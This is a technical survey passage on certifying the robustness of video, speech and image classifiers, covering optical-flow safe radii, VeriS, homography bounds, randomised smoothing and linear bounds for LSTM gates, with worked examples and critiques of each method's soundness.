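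A smaller step doesn't solve this when there are many flow values. Once n is greater than 4, w is greater than τ, so the region that a grid point has to represent includes its immediate neighbours. If any grid point is misclassified, every path of single steps from the original clip to that point includes a correctly classified grid point next to a misclassified one. The condition fails there because the two labels differ within a distance w.

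The condition can therefore hold throughout a neighbourhood only if no grid point in it has a wrong label. The method can still prove a smaller neighbourhood safe, but the two-sided error bound does not apply to any neighbourhood that includes a harmful change. This undermines the claim that the two bounds converge to the true radius with a guaranteed error.

### The game and the two searches

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe the search for R_grid as a game. The first player chooses the flow between two neighbouring frames, and the second player raises or lowers one value in that flow by τ. They take turns until the network's label changes or the total change exceeds a limit. The game is cooperative because both players want to change the label with the smallest possible total change, and its best result is R_grid.

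The two-player game comes from the method for images in Wu's thesis, which also has a competitive version where the first player looks for the part of an image that is hardest to attack. In the cooperative version for video, the game only organises the possible changes into a tree. The tree grows exponentially with the number of flow values, so two separate programs compute upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest harmful change.

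The upper bound comes from an attack. The program slightly changes one pixel at a time and measures the effect on the flow, on the features that the convolutional network extracts, and on the loss (a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label). It multiplies the change in loss per unit of feature change by the feature change per unit of flow change, which gives the change in loss per unit of flow change. The program then alters the flow in the direction that increases the loss. Any clip it finds that the network mislabels gives a valid upper bound, without needing a Lipschitz constant.

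This gradient takes around 30 minutes per frame to compute because the program has to try every pixel. A 224 × 224 frame has 50,176 pixels, so each takes about 36 milliseconds. A five-frame clip needs about two and a half hours before the first iteration of the attack, and each iteration takes minutes.

The lower bound comes from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* always continues from the node with the smallest estimated total distance, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate of the remaining distance never exceeds the true value, it is called admissible, and A* cannot overlook a shorter path. For images, Wu uses the lead divided by L₁ + L₂ as this estimate, which varies from node to node. For video, the estimate is the grid width, √n·τ, at every node. Adding the same number to every node does not change their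 order, so the program examines grid points in order of distance from the original. The lower bound rises when the program has searched a whole level of the tree without finding a wrong label. Early iterations take minutes, but later the bound can take hours to rise again.

### Results on two clips

The network in the experiments uses VGG16, trained on ImageNet, to extract features from one frame per second of video. A single LSTM layer then processes the features in order. Wu reports 99.72% accuracy on test clips from UCF-101, compared with 50.84% for the 3D CNN that Varghese and colleagues trained on all 101 classes. Many UCF-101 clips share an original video with other clips, so a split that puts clips from the same video in both the training and test sets could explain part of the difference.

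| Clip | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio | Label after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HammerThrow | 52.95 after 1,000 iterations | 5,670.31 after 20 iterations | 107 | FrontCrawl, 99.86% confidence |
| FloorGymnastics | 146.61 after 1,500 iterations | 2,100.45 after 20 iterations | 14 | FrontCrawl, 97.04% confidence |

The HammerThrow clip has five frames and therefore four flows, which contain 401,408 values at two per pixel. If the flow is measured in pixels, a Euclidean length of 5,670 corresponds to a typical change of about 9 pixels per flow value, and a length of 52.95 to about 0.08 pixels. The true radius could be anywhere between these two lengths.

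The gap between the bounds can also be wide for still images. For one MNIST image, Wu reports an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012, a ratio of about 237, although the image has only 784 pixels.

The lower bound for HammerThrow is also hard to explain as the result of a complete search. Each flow value can go up or down, so the original clip has 802,816 neighbours on the grid. In 1,000 iterations the program can finish only the first level of the tree, where a single flow value has changed by τ. The nearest grid points on the next level are √2·τ away. For the bound to reach 52.95 this way, τ would have to be at least 37, which makes w about 11,900. But the attack found a wrong label at 5,670, well within that distance, so the Lipschitz condition would already fail at the original clip.

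The search may have covered far fewer flow values, in which case the bound would apply only to changes in the selected values. Wu compares searches over different numbers of flow values on a HammerThrow clip and finds that the lower bound rises faster with fewer. Alternatively, most of the 52.95 may come from the estimate that A* adds to the distance, and that estimate relies on the assumed Lipschitz constant.

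If the condition holds on the full grid, the search adds very little. The condition implies that everything within w of the original clip is safe, and for 401,408 flow values w is about 317τ. Each step changes the distance by at most τ, so all grid points up to 316 steps away are within w. Checking them one by one cannot prove more than we can already prove from the Lipschitz constant and one run of the network.

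### The brightness experiment

In another test on the HammerThrow clip, the program brightens whole frames instead of changing individual flow values. The lower bound stays at 387.97 for the first five iterations, one per frame, and reaches 548.68 after ten.

A frame of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so increasing every value by one unit changes the frame by a distance of √150,528 ≈ 387.98. The first bound matches this increase in one frame, and the second matches it in two frames, since √2 × 387.98 ≈ 548.69. The reported figures seem to be cut off after two decimals rather than rounded. Both bounds are distances between pixel values, so they are not comparable with the 52.95 measured on flow.

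The unit is probably one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 an increase of one unit would turn a black frame white. Wu concludes that any frame-level brightness increase below 548.68 is safe. If all five frames brighten together, the limit is only 0.63 grey levels. For clips stored in whole grey levels, the guarantee covers just five altered clips, each with one frame brighter by one level. Running the network on those five clips would prove the same thing without a Lipschitz constant.

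### What the lower bound rests on

Wu names the assumed Lipschitz constant as the method's main potential limitation. The constant must be valid but need not be tight. Networks built from the usual layers have such a constant when their inputs are bounded, but the proof requires its value, or at least a guarantee that it is small enough for the chosen τ. In the image method that the video method builds on, Wu assumes that a suitable constant exists and fixes τ instead of calculating it from the constant.

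For a network like VGG16, a valid constant can be very large. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, and if each one doubled distances, together they would multiply distances by 8,192. If both L₁ and L₂ had this value, a lead of 10 would guarantee the label only within a distance of 0.0006. Estimating the constant from sampled inputs gives smaller values, but they don't prove that the label stays the same.

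A second gap is that the grid consists of flows, while the Lipschitz condition in the proof concerns distances between videos, because the network receives frames. Wu notes that the relation between the grid width in flows and the grid width in pixels depends on the flow algorithm, but does not pursue it further.

This relation can vary a great deal within one frame. At a sharp edge between black (0) and white (255), moving the picture by half a pixel can change a pixel value by about 127. On a plain white wall, the same movement changes nothing. If the network's label is safe for pixel changes of up to 10, a movement of only about 0.04 pixels is safe at the edge. A sound version of the method would need a constant K such that the pixels never change by more than K times the change in flow, and the condition would become

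w ≤ m/(K(L₁ + L₂)).

The plain wall also makes it unclear which distance the method measures. Suppose the program adds 3 pixels of movement to the flow there. The rebuilt frame looks the same as before, so a flow algorithm still returns the original flow. The definition of R_grid uses the change the program made to the flow, while the game's reward uses the difference between the original flow and the flow of the rebuilt clip. On the wall, the first distance is positive and the second is zero.

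The sampling rate adds to this problem. The flow equation is an approximation for small movements, but the frames in these experiments are one second apart. A hammer thrower can make a full turn in that time, so the arrows between two frames may differ greatly from the actual motion.

### Later work

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies the maximum safe radius to text instead of video. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, includes the video method as an example and shows safe and unsafe flow changes for a HammerThrow clip.

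Later attacks have targeted newer video models. The attack by Babu and colleagues uses two cooperating agents, somewhat like the two players here. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for video classifiers, reports success rates above 60% for targeted attacks on many models. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate model on unchanged clips but was highly vulnerable to attack. Older models such as TSN were less accurate but withstood the attacks better.

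## Camera motion, filters and time shifts: changes with few parameters

A slight turn of the camera changes nearly every pixel of a clip, but a single angle describes the whole change. Similarly, an echo in a room needs only two parameters, a delay and a loudness. For such changes, the perturbation set consists of the clips T(x₀, κ), where T is the transformation, x₀ is the original clip, and the parameters κ range over a small region, such as all angles from 0 to 5 degrees.

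An ℓ∞ ball is a poor substitute for the set of inputs that these changes can produce. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some pixel values change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball that includes the shifted picture therefore needs ε = 1, and a ball that large contains every possible picture. A program can search one or two parameters thoroughly, but not 92,160 separate pixel values or an optical flow with two values per pixel.

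### Writing the change into the network

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (FSE software engineering conference, July 2026) introduces VeriS, a tool that expresses a change to a recording as extra layers in front of the network. The extended network's only input is z, which sets how much the recording is changed, from not at all at z = 0 to fully at z = 1. A standard verifier then has to prove that the network's answer is the same for every z in a given range.

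For a filter, one linear layer is enough. If x is the recording and y is its filtered version, the layer computes

x + z(y − x).

The verifier does not need to model the filter, because the filtered recording y is a fixed list of numbers. For the same reason, the proof covers only mixtures of the original recording and y. Mixing a recording equally with its low-pass version, which lacks the high frequencies, is not the same as applying a gentler low-pass filter, so the proof does not cover the gentler filter. Similarly, a proof for one echo does not cover an echo with a different delay.

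Verification is much easier with a single input, z. Each ReLU in the first layer after the mixing switches at most once as z increases, so 50 ReLUs divide the range of z into at most 51 pieces. With five inputs, 50 ReLUs can divide the input space into over two million pieces. Later layers add more pieces, but a verifier can still make good progress by splitting the range of z. The leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, solved 90% to 95% of the filter problems on speech and heart recordings when it split z, but only 20% to 39% when it split neurons.

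VeriS can also warp time, so that parts of a recording play faster or slower. Sample i of the new recording takes its value from position i + z·cᵢ of the old one, where cᵢ is a fixed offset. This position usually falls between two stored samples, so the program interpolates:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ max(0, 1 − |i + z·cᵢ − j|)·xⱼ.

For the recording 1, 2, 3, 4 and the offsets 0.2, −1.3, 0.4, −1.2, the formula gives 1.2, 0.7, 3.4, 2.8 at z = 1. The small network in the paper's worked example gives 1.3 and 3.2 for the second and fourth values, because its time shift reverses direction at a stored sample instead of continuing past it. The proof reported for that example therefore covers a slightly different change from the one the formula defines, but the general construction uses the correct formula.

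### What VeriS proved about speech

The speech experiments use two convolutional networks that recognise spoken commands from 4,000 samples of the sound wave. The filters are low-pass, high-pass and echo, and the time warps follow linear, sinusoidal and Gaussian patterns. The verifier NeuralSAT had 30 seconds for each filter problem and 60 seconds for each time-warp problem.

| Change | Range of z | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
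|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0 to 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Filters | 0 to 0.5 | 349 | 1 | 10 |
| Filters | 0 to 1 | 296 | 45 | 19 |
| Time warps | 0 to 0.1 | 281 | 0 | 79 |
| Time warps | 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Time warps | 0 to 0.3 | 19 | 0 | 341 |

These proofs are deterministic and cover every value of z in the range, with no sampling and no assumed constant. Across speech, heart recordings and images, the paper reports 78% of 5,508 problems as verified, but this includes problems where the verifier found a counterexample. The verifier proved robustness in 3,529 cases, or 64%.

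For speech, the filter results are strong and the time-warp results are weak. VeriS's developers take the lack of counterexamples for time warps as a sign that warping preserves the signal's structure, but 700 of the 1,080 speech problems remained undecided. Running the network at a thousand values of z would be a simple check, and would probably find a counterexample if a substantial part of the range produced one.

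Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the warping layers. The formula needs a weight for each pair of positions i and j, or 4,000² = 16 million weights, and VeriS uses three ReLUs to compute each one. This accounts for the 48 million neurons the paper reports, compared with 41,000 for the filter problems. If the warp moves samples only a short distance, nearly all the weights are always zero.

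A smaller encoding should be possible. As z grows, the value of each new sample changes linearly, with a bend only when its position passes a stored sample. If each sample moves by at most ten positions, it has at most ten bends. One ReLU can produce each bend, so the whole warp would need at most 40,000 ReLUs.

The developers also found that the verifiers solved none of the 1,944 warp problems until VeriS replaced each absolute value |x| with max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They attribute part of the improvement to tighter bounds, but it more likely comes from the verifiers' better support for ReLUs, which includes splitting them. The usual triangles around the two ReLUs add up to exactly the triangle around |x|, so they give no tighter bounds. On [−1, 2], for example, both give the upper line (x + 4)/3.

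To test whether the single parameter matters, the developers replaced the filters with a separate interval for each input value. With these intervals, the verifier proved none of the 3,564 filter problems on speech, heart recordings and images, while VeriS proved 2,582. It reported counterexamples for all but 18 problems, but the developers consider these counterexamples spurious because they violate the filter's constraints. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the single parameter, because the intervals were wide enough to cover every filter whose weights lie between two limits. A fairer test would limit each value to the interval between xᵢ and yᵢ.

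Real recordings usually also contain some independent noise. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues address the combination of correlated distortions and independent noise in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*. This problem is harder because a separate noise variable for each of 4,000 samples would give the extended network 4,001 inputs, and splitting z would no longer be enough.

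### Bounding each pixel as the camera moves

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) certifies image classifiers against camera motion. A homography maps one view of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, to another. Unlike a rotation or shear of the picture, it includes perspective by dividing by the depth of each point, so nearer parts of the surface move further.

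Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Let f be the focal length in pixels and θ the angle between the camera's axis and the ray through a pixel in the new picture. In the simplest case, along the horizontal line through the centre, that pixel takes its value from a point in the old picture at a distance

f·tan(ψ + θ)

from the centre. With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the pixel at the centre takes its value from 8.7 pixels away. A pixel 16 places to the side takes its value from 9.1 pixels away. Durand and colleagues also note that for a pure rotation the formula holds even if the scene is not flat, because depth does not affect it. If the camera changes position, the scene has to be roughly flat, with nothing blocking the view.

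As ψ changes, a pixel's value follows a wavy curve, because the point it is read from passes over light and dark areas. The method encloses this curve between linear pieces. For the lower bound, it computes the curve at sample angles and fits lines below those points. The curve could still dip below a line between samples, so the method searches for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the curve and lowers the line by that amount.

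This search uses a Lipschitz constant. If the excess is J₀ at one end of an interval of width w and J₁ at the other, and it changes by at most L per degree, then inside the interval it is at most

(J₀ + J₁)/2 + L·w/2.

For example, with values of 0.02 and 0.03 at the ends, a width of 0.1 degrees and L = 1, the excess is at most 0.075. If this bound is too imprecise, the program halves the interval and repeats the calculation. In the main experiments, it stops when the error is below 0.01 or after 5,000 steps.

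The guarantee is deterministic because Durand and colleagues derive L from the formula for the pixel instead of estimating it from samples. Unlike the constant in the optical-flow method, L describes only how a picture changes with the camera angle. A standard verifier then checks the network.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, on 100 images from each dataset. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

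| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 |
| Movement along x, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 |
| Movement along y, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 |
| Movement along z, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 |

The networks do best on roll and movement along y, which involve no perspective in this set-up. Durand and colleagues add that training often includes similar changes. On GTSRB traffic signs, the verifier proved no image robust against any of the six changes. It timed out 178 times, or in 30% of cases if it tried every image with every change.

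Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses, but these percentages are only lower bounds on robustness. Their verifier, VENUS, is complete for the set that the linear pieces describe. That set also contains pictures that the transformation cannot produce, because each pixel can take any value between its two bounds, regardless of the other pixels' values.

Robustness is much harder to prove over larger parameter ranges. For yaw on MNIST, the share of pictures proved robust falls from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Splitting a large range into smaller ones gives tighter bounds but requires more runs. The result also depends on how the picture's borders are filled, since a turning camera sees areas that the original picture does not contain. On CIFAR-10, for yaw up to 2.5 degrees, filling these areas with black gives 34%, while repeating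 or mirroring the edge gives 42%.

In a more practical test, Durand and colleagues used a classifier that helps pilots determine whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm, but only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The network had not been trained to be robust.

All these tests use single images. In a video, a crooked camera mount would rotate every frame by the same angle, so one parameter would still describe the whole clip. Vibration could rotate each frame by a different angle, so a 30-frame clip would need 30 parameters. The pixel bounds would be no harder to compute, since each pixel depends only on the angle of its own frame, but the verifier would have to cover all combinations of the 30 angles.

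Computing the bounds is slow, though. On a laptop, it took an average of 42 seconds for MNIST, 293 seconds for GTSRB and 1,859 seconds for CIFAR-10. If the time grows in proportion to the number of frames, a 30-frame clip would take about two and a half hours for GTSRB-sized images and about 15 hours for CIFAR-10. The earlier method was slower still, taking 910 seconds for rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, compared with 99 seconds for the new one.

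### Searching the network's output along a curve

Another approach skips the pixel bounds and searches for the camera angle or other parameter that gives the correct class its smallest lead. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) does this with a method called H²V, which only has to run the network on transformed inputs, so the network's internal structure matters much less. According to Varghese and colleagues, H²V scales to large image networks and to 3D CNNs for video.

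H²V reduces several parameters to one with a Hilbert curve, a line that folds back and forth until it passes through every point of a square or cube. Points close together on the curve are also close together in the cube, but distances shrink more slowly. With d parameters, two points a distance s apart along the curve can be about s^(1/d) apart in the cube, up to a constant factor. The lead g of the correct class along the curve therefore satisfies a Hölder condition instead of a Lipschitz one:

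|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ H·|s − t|^(1/d).

If the constant H is known, each run of the network at a point on the curve rules out a wrong answer on a stretch around it.

The curve simplifies the search, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and every point must be within 0.01 of a sample. The search then takes on the order of 100 samples for one parameter, 10,000 for two, and 10¹² for the six parameters of general camera motion. An adaptive search often takes fewer because it can skip regions where the lead is large.

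The larger problem is that H²V estimates H during the search. Suppose the lead is 1 nearly everywhere but falls to −0.5 in a narrow dip around z = 0.37. Samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on are all 1, so the estimated constant is zero and H²V reports the network as robust. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that Hölder optimisation can converge to a local minimum and give an incorrect robustness result, and identify conditions intended to address this. Without a proven value or upper bound for H, the result depends on the estimate.

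An earlier method, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), divides the parameter space into boxes, runs the network at the centre of each, and uses estimated local slopes to decide which boxes to divide further. It has a similar weakness because, as Varghese and colleagues point out, its soundness cannot be guaranteed.

### Voting over random noise

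Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the network rather than the network itself. The program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines the smoothed classifier's output for an input x as the class the network is most likely to return for x + e, where each entry of e is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

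Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Position* (2025) gives this formula with a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

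The formula works for any network because it only considers how far the cloud of noise moves. If the input changes by δ, the cloud moves by the same amount. Some noisy copies that used to vote for the winner now fall outside its region. The worst possible region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and its share of the votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

When there are only two classes, this reaches one half at exactly ‖δ‖ = r.

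The guarantee is statistical because the program can only estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. Unlike the probabilistic mode in *NNV3*, smoothing covers every change within the radius, including one an attacker chooses. The guarantee can fail only if the sampled votes were misleading, and the user can set the probability of that to 0.1%, for example. A deployed system also has to estimate the majority by sampling, so it can occasionally return a different answer from the ideal smoothed classifier.

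More samples allow a larger certified radius. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 2.46σ, and 100,000 certify at most 3.81σ. Judging from Varghese and colleagues' IBP times, one pass through their UCF-101 network takes about 36 milliseconds. At that speed, each clip would take 36 seconds with 1,000 samples and an hour with 100,000, although processing many copies at once would reduce these times.

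*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits smoothing with the first certificates for ImageNet models, which had been intractable for other methods. But it notes that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only Euclidean balls. The factor √n that weakens Lipschitz certificates therefore applies here too. For an input of 92,160 values, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees an ε of only 1/304 ≈ 0.0033, which is less than one grey level. *GSmooth* (2022) cites two earlier papers that describe this as a curse of dimensionality for the ℓ∞ norm.

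The radius must be 1.19 to cover a change of one grey level in every value of such a clip. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, this requires a σ of at least 0.31, or about 80 grey levels. For a full-size UCF-101 clip with 7.9 million values, σ must be at least 2.9, nearly three times the range from black to white.

Smoothing compares better with other video verifiers than these numbers might imply. STBP-Lipschitz certified 18.36% of the reduced UCF-101 clips at ε = 0.001, and a smoothed classifier that reached a radius of 1 would cover a larger ε. If the scene is still, the network can also use the extra frames to reduce noise. Averaging 30 frames reduces the noise by a factor of √30, which cancels the √30 increase in the σ required for a given ε. A network that has to recognise motion can't average its frames like this.

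### Noise on the parameters

Adding the noise to the parameters of a transformation avoids the dimension problem. Suppose the program turns the camera by random angles with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the winning class gets 99% of the votes. The certified radius is 2.33 degrees, whether the clip has a thousand pixels or a million. With six camera parameters, each divided by the standard deviation of its noise, a radius r still covers changes of up to r/√6 ≈ 0.41r in each of them at the same time.

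This requires changes to add up, meaning that an attacker's change of b followed by a random change of a must have the same result as a single change of a + b. Volume changes measured in decibels add up as long as the recording does not clip. Rotations of a picture don't, because the program has to interpolate between pixels. Two rotations by 10 degrees blur the picture more than one rotation by 20 degrees, and rotation may also cut off the corners.

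*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which describes the first smoothing method for image transformations, treats this difference as an additional error. One version of its guarantee bounds the error statistically, and another computes which original pictures could have produced the transformed one. *GSmooth* aims to extend smoothing to more complex transformations that lack convenient mathematical properties.

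Hu and colleagues apply smoothing to camera motion. Durand and colleagues note that this method needs a point cloud of the scene, which is a list of points with their positions in three dimensions. A point cloud lets the method produce each view directly from the scene instead of from an already transformed picture, so the camera parameters can be added before the picture is drawn. It also supplies the depth that determines how far each point moves in the picture when the camera changes position. The homography method needs no point cloud, but it works only for flat scenes or pure rotations.

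### Trying every change in a finite set

If there are few enough permitted changes, the program can run the network on every changed input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early example, the 2017 framework VeriVis. VeriVis covers 12 image transformations, such as rotation, blurring and changes of contrast, each with one main parameter that has a limited number of values.

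*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) applies enumeration to time shifts. The classifier is a spiking network, which communicates in discrete pulses, and it recognises 35 spoken commands from recordings also encoded as pulses. Its input is a table of pulse counts for 140 features in 5-millisecond time bins. A permitted change moves one count to an adjacent time bin within the same feature.

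Dikmen tested all 725,070 such changes around 100 recordings. The network classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but at least one change made it misclassify 13 of those 84. The other 71 are robust to every change tested, so the certified accuracy for this perturbation set is 71%. The result involves no over-approximation and no confidence level.

Average accuracy does not show these failures. If the program picks one change at random for each recording, the expected accuracy rises from 84.00% to 84.54%, because some changes correct a wrong answer. Five recordings account for 93.21% of all harmful changes, while others have only a few. Attacks with a limited number of attempts missed some of these rare cases. When Dikmen used gradients to order the changes, finding all 13 vulnerable recordings required trying 73.45% of all possible changes to the correctly classified recordings.

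In the published implementation, recordings processed in the same batch could affect one another's results, and reordering the batches changed 531 labels. Dikmen therefore processed each recording alone for the main results. When the 25,820 changes that had altered a label were rerun on both a CPU and a GPU, the labels matched in 99.90% of cases, and all 13 vulnerable recordings remained vulnerable.

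Enumeration soon becomes impractical when changes can be combined. Each recording has about 7,250 single changes on average, which gives roughly 26 million pairs and over 60 billion triples. At 10 milliseconds per run, the pairs alone would take three days per recording.

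## Bounding the gates of an LSTM with planes

A verifier can try every possible change when only one pulse count can change at a time. If every value in a recording can change independently, it has to bound the operations inside the network instead. In an LSTM, the hardest operations to bound are products whose two factors both depend on the input. Pal and Johnson's star-set rule for such products is unsound. Three other methods enclose each product between two planes, which lets back-substitution continue through it.

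### Three products at every step

At step t, an LSTM cell combines the new input xₜ with its own previous output hₜ₋₁:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_o)
- candidate: c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_c)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
- output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the state leaves the cell. A verifier therefore has to bound two kinds of surface, σ(x)·y at the forget gate and σ(x)·tanh(y) at the other two.

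A function of one variable is much easier to enclose than a product surface. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the sigmoid is concave above zero, so the straight line between two points of the curve lies below it there. Below zero the curve is convex and the line lies above it. The product surfaces are neither convex nor concave, and the best plane has no simple formula. An LSTM layer with 32 memory cells that runs for seven steps computes 3 × 32 × 7 = 672 products, and the error in bounding each one widens the ranges that the next step starts from.

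Take again a gate g in [0.2, 0.8] and a value u in [−1, 1], whose product intervals confine only to ±0.8. We can do better by using the fact that g − 0.2 and u + 1 are never negative. Their product is then also at least zero, and multiplying it out gives gu ≥ −g + 0.2u + 0.2. The other three pairs of limits work the same way, so altogether

gu ≥ −g + 0.2u + 0.2 and gu ≥ g + 0.8u − 0.8,

gu ≤ g + 0.2u − 0.2 and gu ≤ −g + 0.8u + 0.8.

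These are the McCormick bounds, the standard linear bounds for a product. At the centre, where g = 0.5 and u = 0, the true product is 0. The McCormick bounds there are ±0.3, and the interval bounds are ±0.8.

The planes also keep some of the dependence between the two factors. In the earlier case of a gate that closes as the value rises, g = 0.5 − 0.3u, the upper plane g + 0.2u − 0.2 becomes 0.3 − 0.1u. This is at most 0.4, much closer to the true maximum of 0.21 than the interval bound is.

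The three methods fit planes directly to the surfaces σ(x)·y and σ(x)·tanh(y). If they used only McCormick bounds for the products, they would also have to bound the sigmoid and the tanh separately, which would add to the error from the McCormick bounds.

### POPQORN

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended linear relaxation to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. For each product, the program uses the ranges of the two inputs to find one plane above the product's surface and one below it. Such planes always exist, because the product's largest and smallest values over those ranges give two horizontal ones. The program finds tighter planes by gradient descent, keeping each on its own side of the surface.

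Back-substitution then starts at the class scores. It replaces oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) with a plane, expands cₜ by its definition, replaces the two products in it with planes, and moves to the previous time step. The final bounds are sound if every plane lies on the correct side of the function it bounds over its whole rectangle.

The planes depend on the input ranges and hence on ε, so no formula gives the largest ε that the method can certify. POPQORN finds it by binary search, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure. The test for success bounds each class score separately, as Pal and Johnson's robustness measure does, so it is stricter than necessary.

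Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images into 4, 7 or 14 slices and fed them to recurrent networks one slice at a time. The table gives the average ε for LSTMs with 32 memory cells. The attack column gives upper bounds on the robust radius.

| Slices | Pixels per slice | Certified ε | Change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 196 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 112 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
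| 14 | 56 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The images have the same 784 pixels in every row of the table, yet the certified ε halves as the number of steps grows from 4 to 14. The products are probably not the main reason, because plain recurrent networks with 32 neurons have no gates and their ratio rises just as much, from 13 to 35. The attack also accounts for some of the gap, since Ko and colleagues tuned it primarily to succeed and only secondarily to keep the change small.

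The computation is slow. Certifying 1,000 images on 16 Nvidia K80 graphics cards took about 4 hours with 4 slices and a day with 14, or roughly 4 and 23 minutes per image on a single card.

In another experiment, Ko and colleagues represented handwritten digits as sequences of pen movements and allowed only one movement to change at a time. Late movements had larger certified bounds than early ones. They attribute this to the digit's shape, since moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* reports the same pattern for slices of images but attributes it to errors from the first slice passing through every later step. Certified bounds alone can't show which explanation is right, but attacks on one movement at a time would help.

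### Prover

Prover, the verifier in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaces the gradient descent for each plane with a small linear program. To find a lower plane Ax + By + C for σ(x)·tanh(y), it computes the ranges of x and y by back-substitution and picks 100 random points in the rectangle they form. It then solves for the A, B and C that keep the plane below the surface at all of these points with the smallest total gap. The linear program has only three unknowns, so solving it takes very little time.

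The plane may still cross the surface between the sampled points. Prover therefore calculates the largest amount by which the plane exceeds the surface in the rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount. Suppose the linear program returns 0.5u − 0.25 for the earlier product gu. At g = 0.8 and u = −1, the plane is −0.75 and the product is −0.8. This excess of 0.05 is the largest in the rectangle, so the corrected plane is 0.5u − 0.3.

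The largest excess can be found without a search, because it must occur at a corner, on an edge or at an interior point where the difference between plane and surface has zero gradient. For σ(x)·y, no such interior point can be a maximum, because the surface is saddle-shaped. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior points are found by solving a quartic equation in σ(x). The correction is exact apart from rounding, so a bad sample can make the plane looser but not unsound. STBP-LJ, by contrast, does not correct the range after sampling.

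### The tightest plane can give a worse proof

Prover's linear program minimises the average gap between the plane and the surface. For the product gu, no lower plane can be above −0.3 at the centre, because the centre is halfway between two corners where the product is 0.2 and −0.8. The product averages 0 over the rectangle, so the smallest possible average gap is 0.3. Both lower McCormick planes achieve this gap, but they can lead to very different results.

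The table shows the lower bounds that four planes give for two possible leads of the correct class.

| Lower plane for gu | Average gap | Lead 1 + gu (truth: 0.2) | Lead 0.7 + gu − 0.8u (truth: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −g + 0.2u + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| g + 0.8u − 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| −0.8 (interval) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.5u − 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best plane for a gate depends on how the rest of the network uses the product. For the lead 1 + gu, the plane g + 0.8u − 0.8 gives a looser bound than the plain interval, even though its average gap is much smaller. The plane falls to −1.4 at the corner g = 0.2, u = −1, while the product is never below −0.8. For the lead 0.7 + gu − 0.8u, the same plane gives the exact minimum, because its 0.8u term cancels the −0.8u in the lead.

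The plane 0.5u − 0.3 is the average of the two lower McCormick planes, and here it is enough to prove both cases. It is not always the best choice. For the lead 0.1 + gu + g, it gives a lower bound of −0.5, while the McCormick plane −g + 0.2u + 0.2 gives the true minimum of 0.1.

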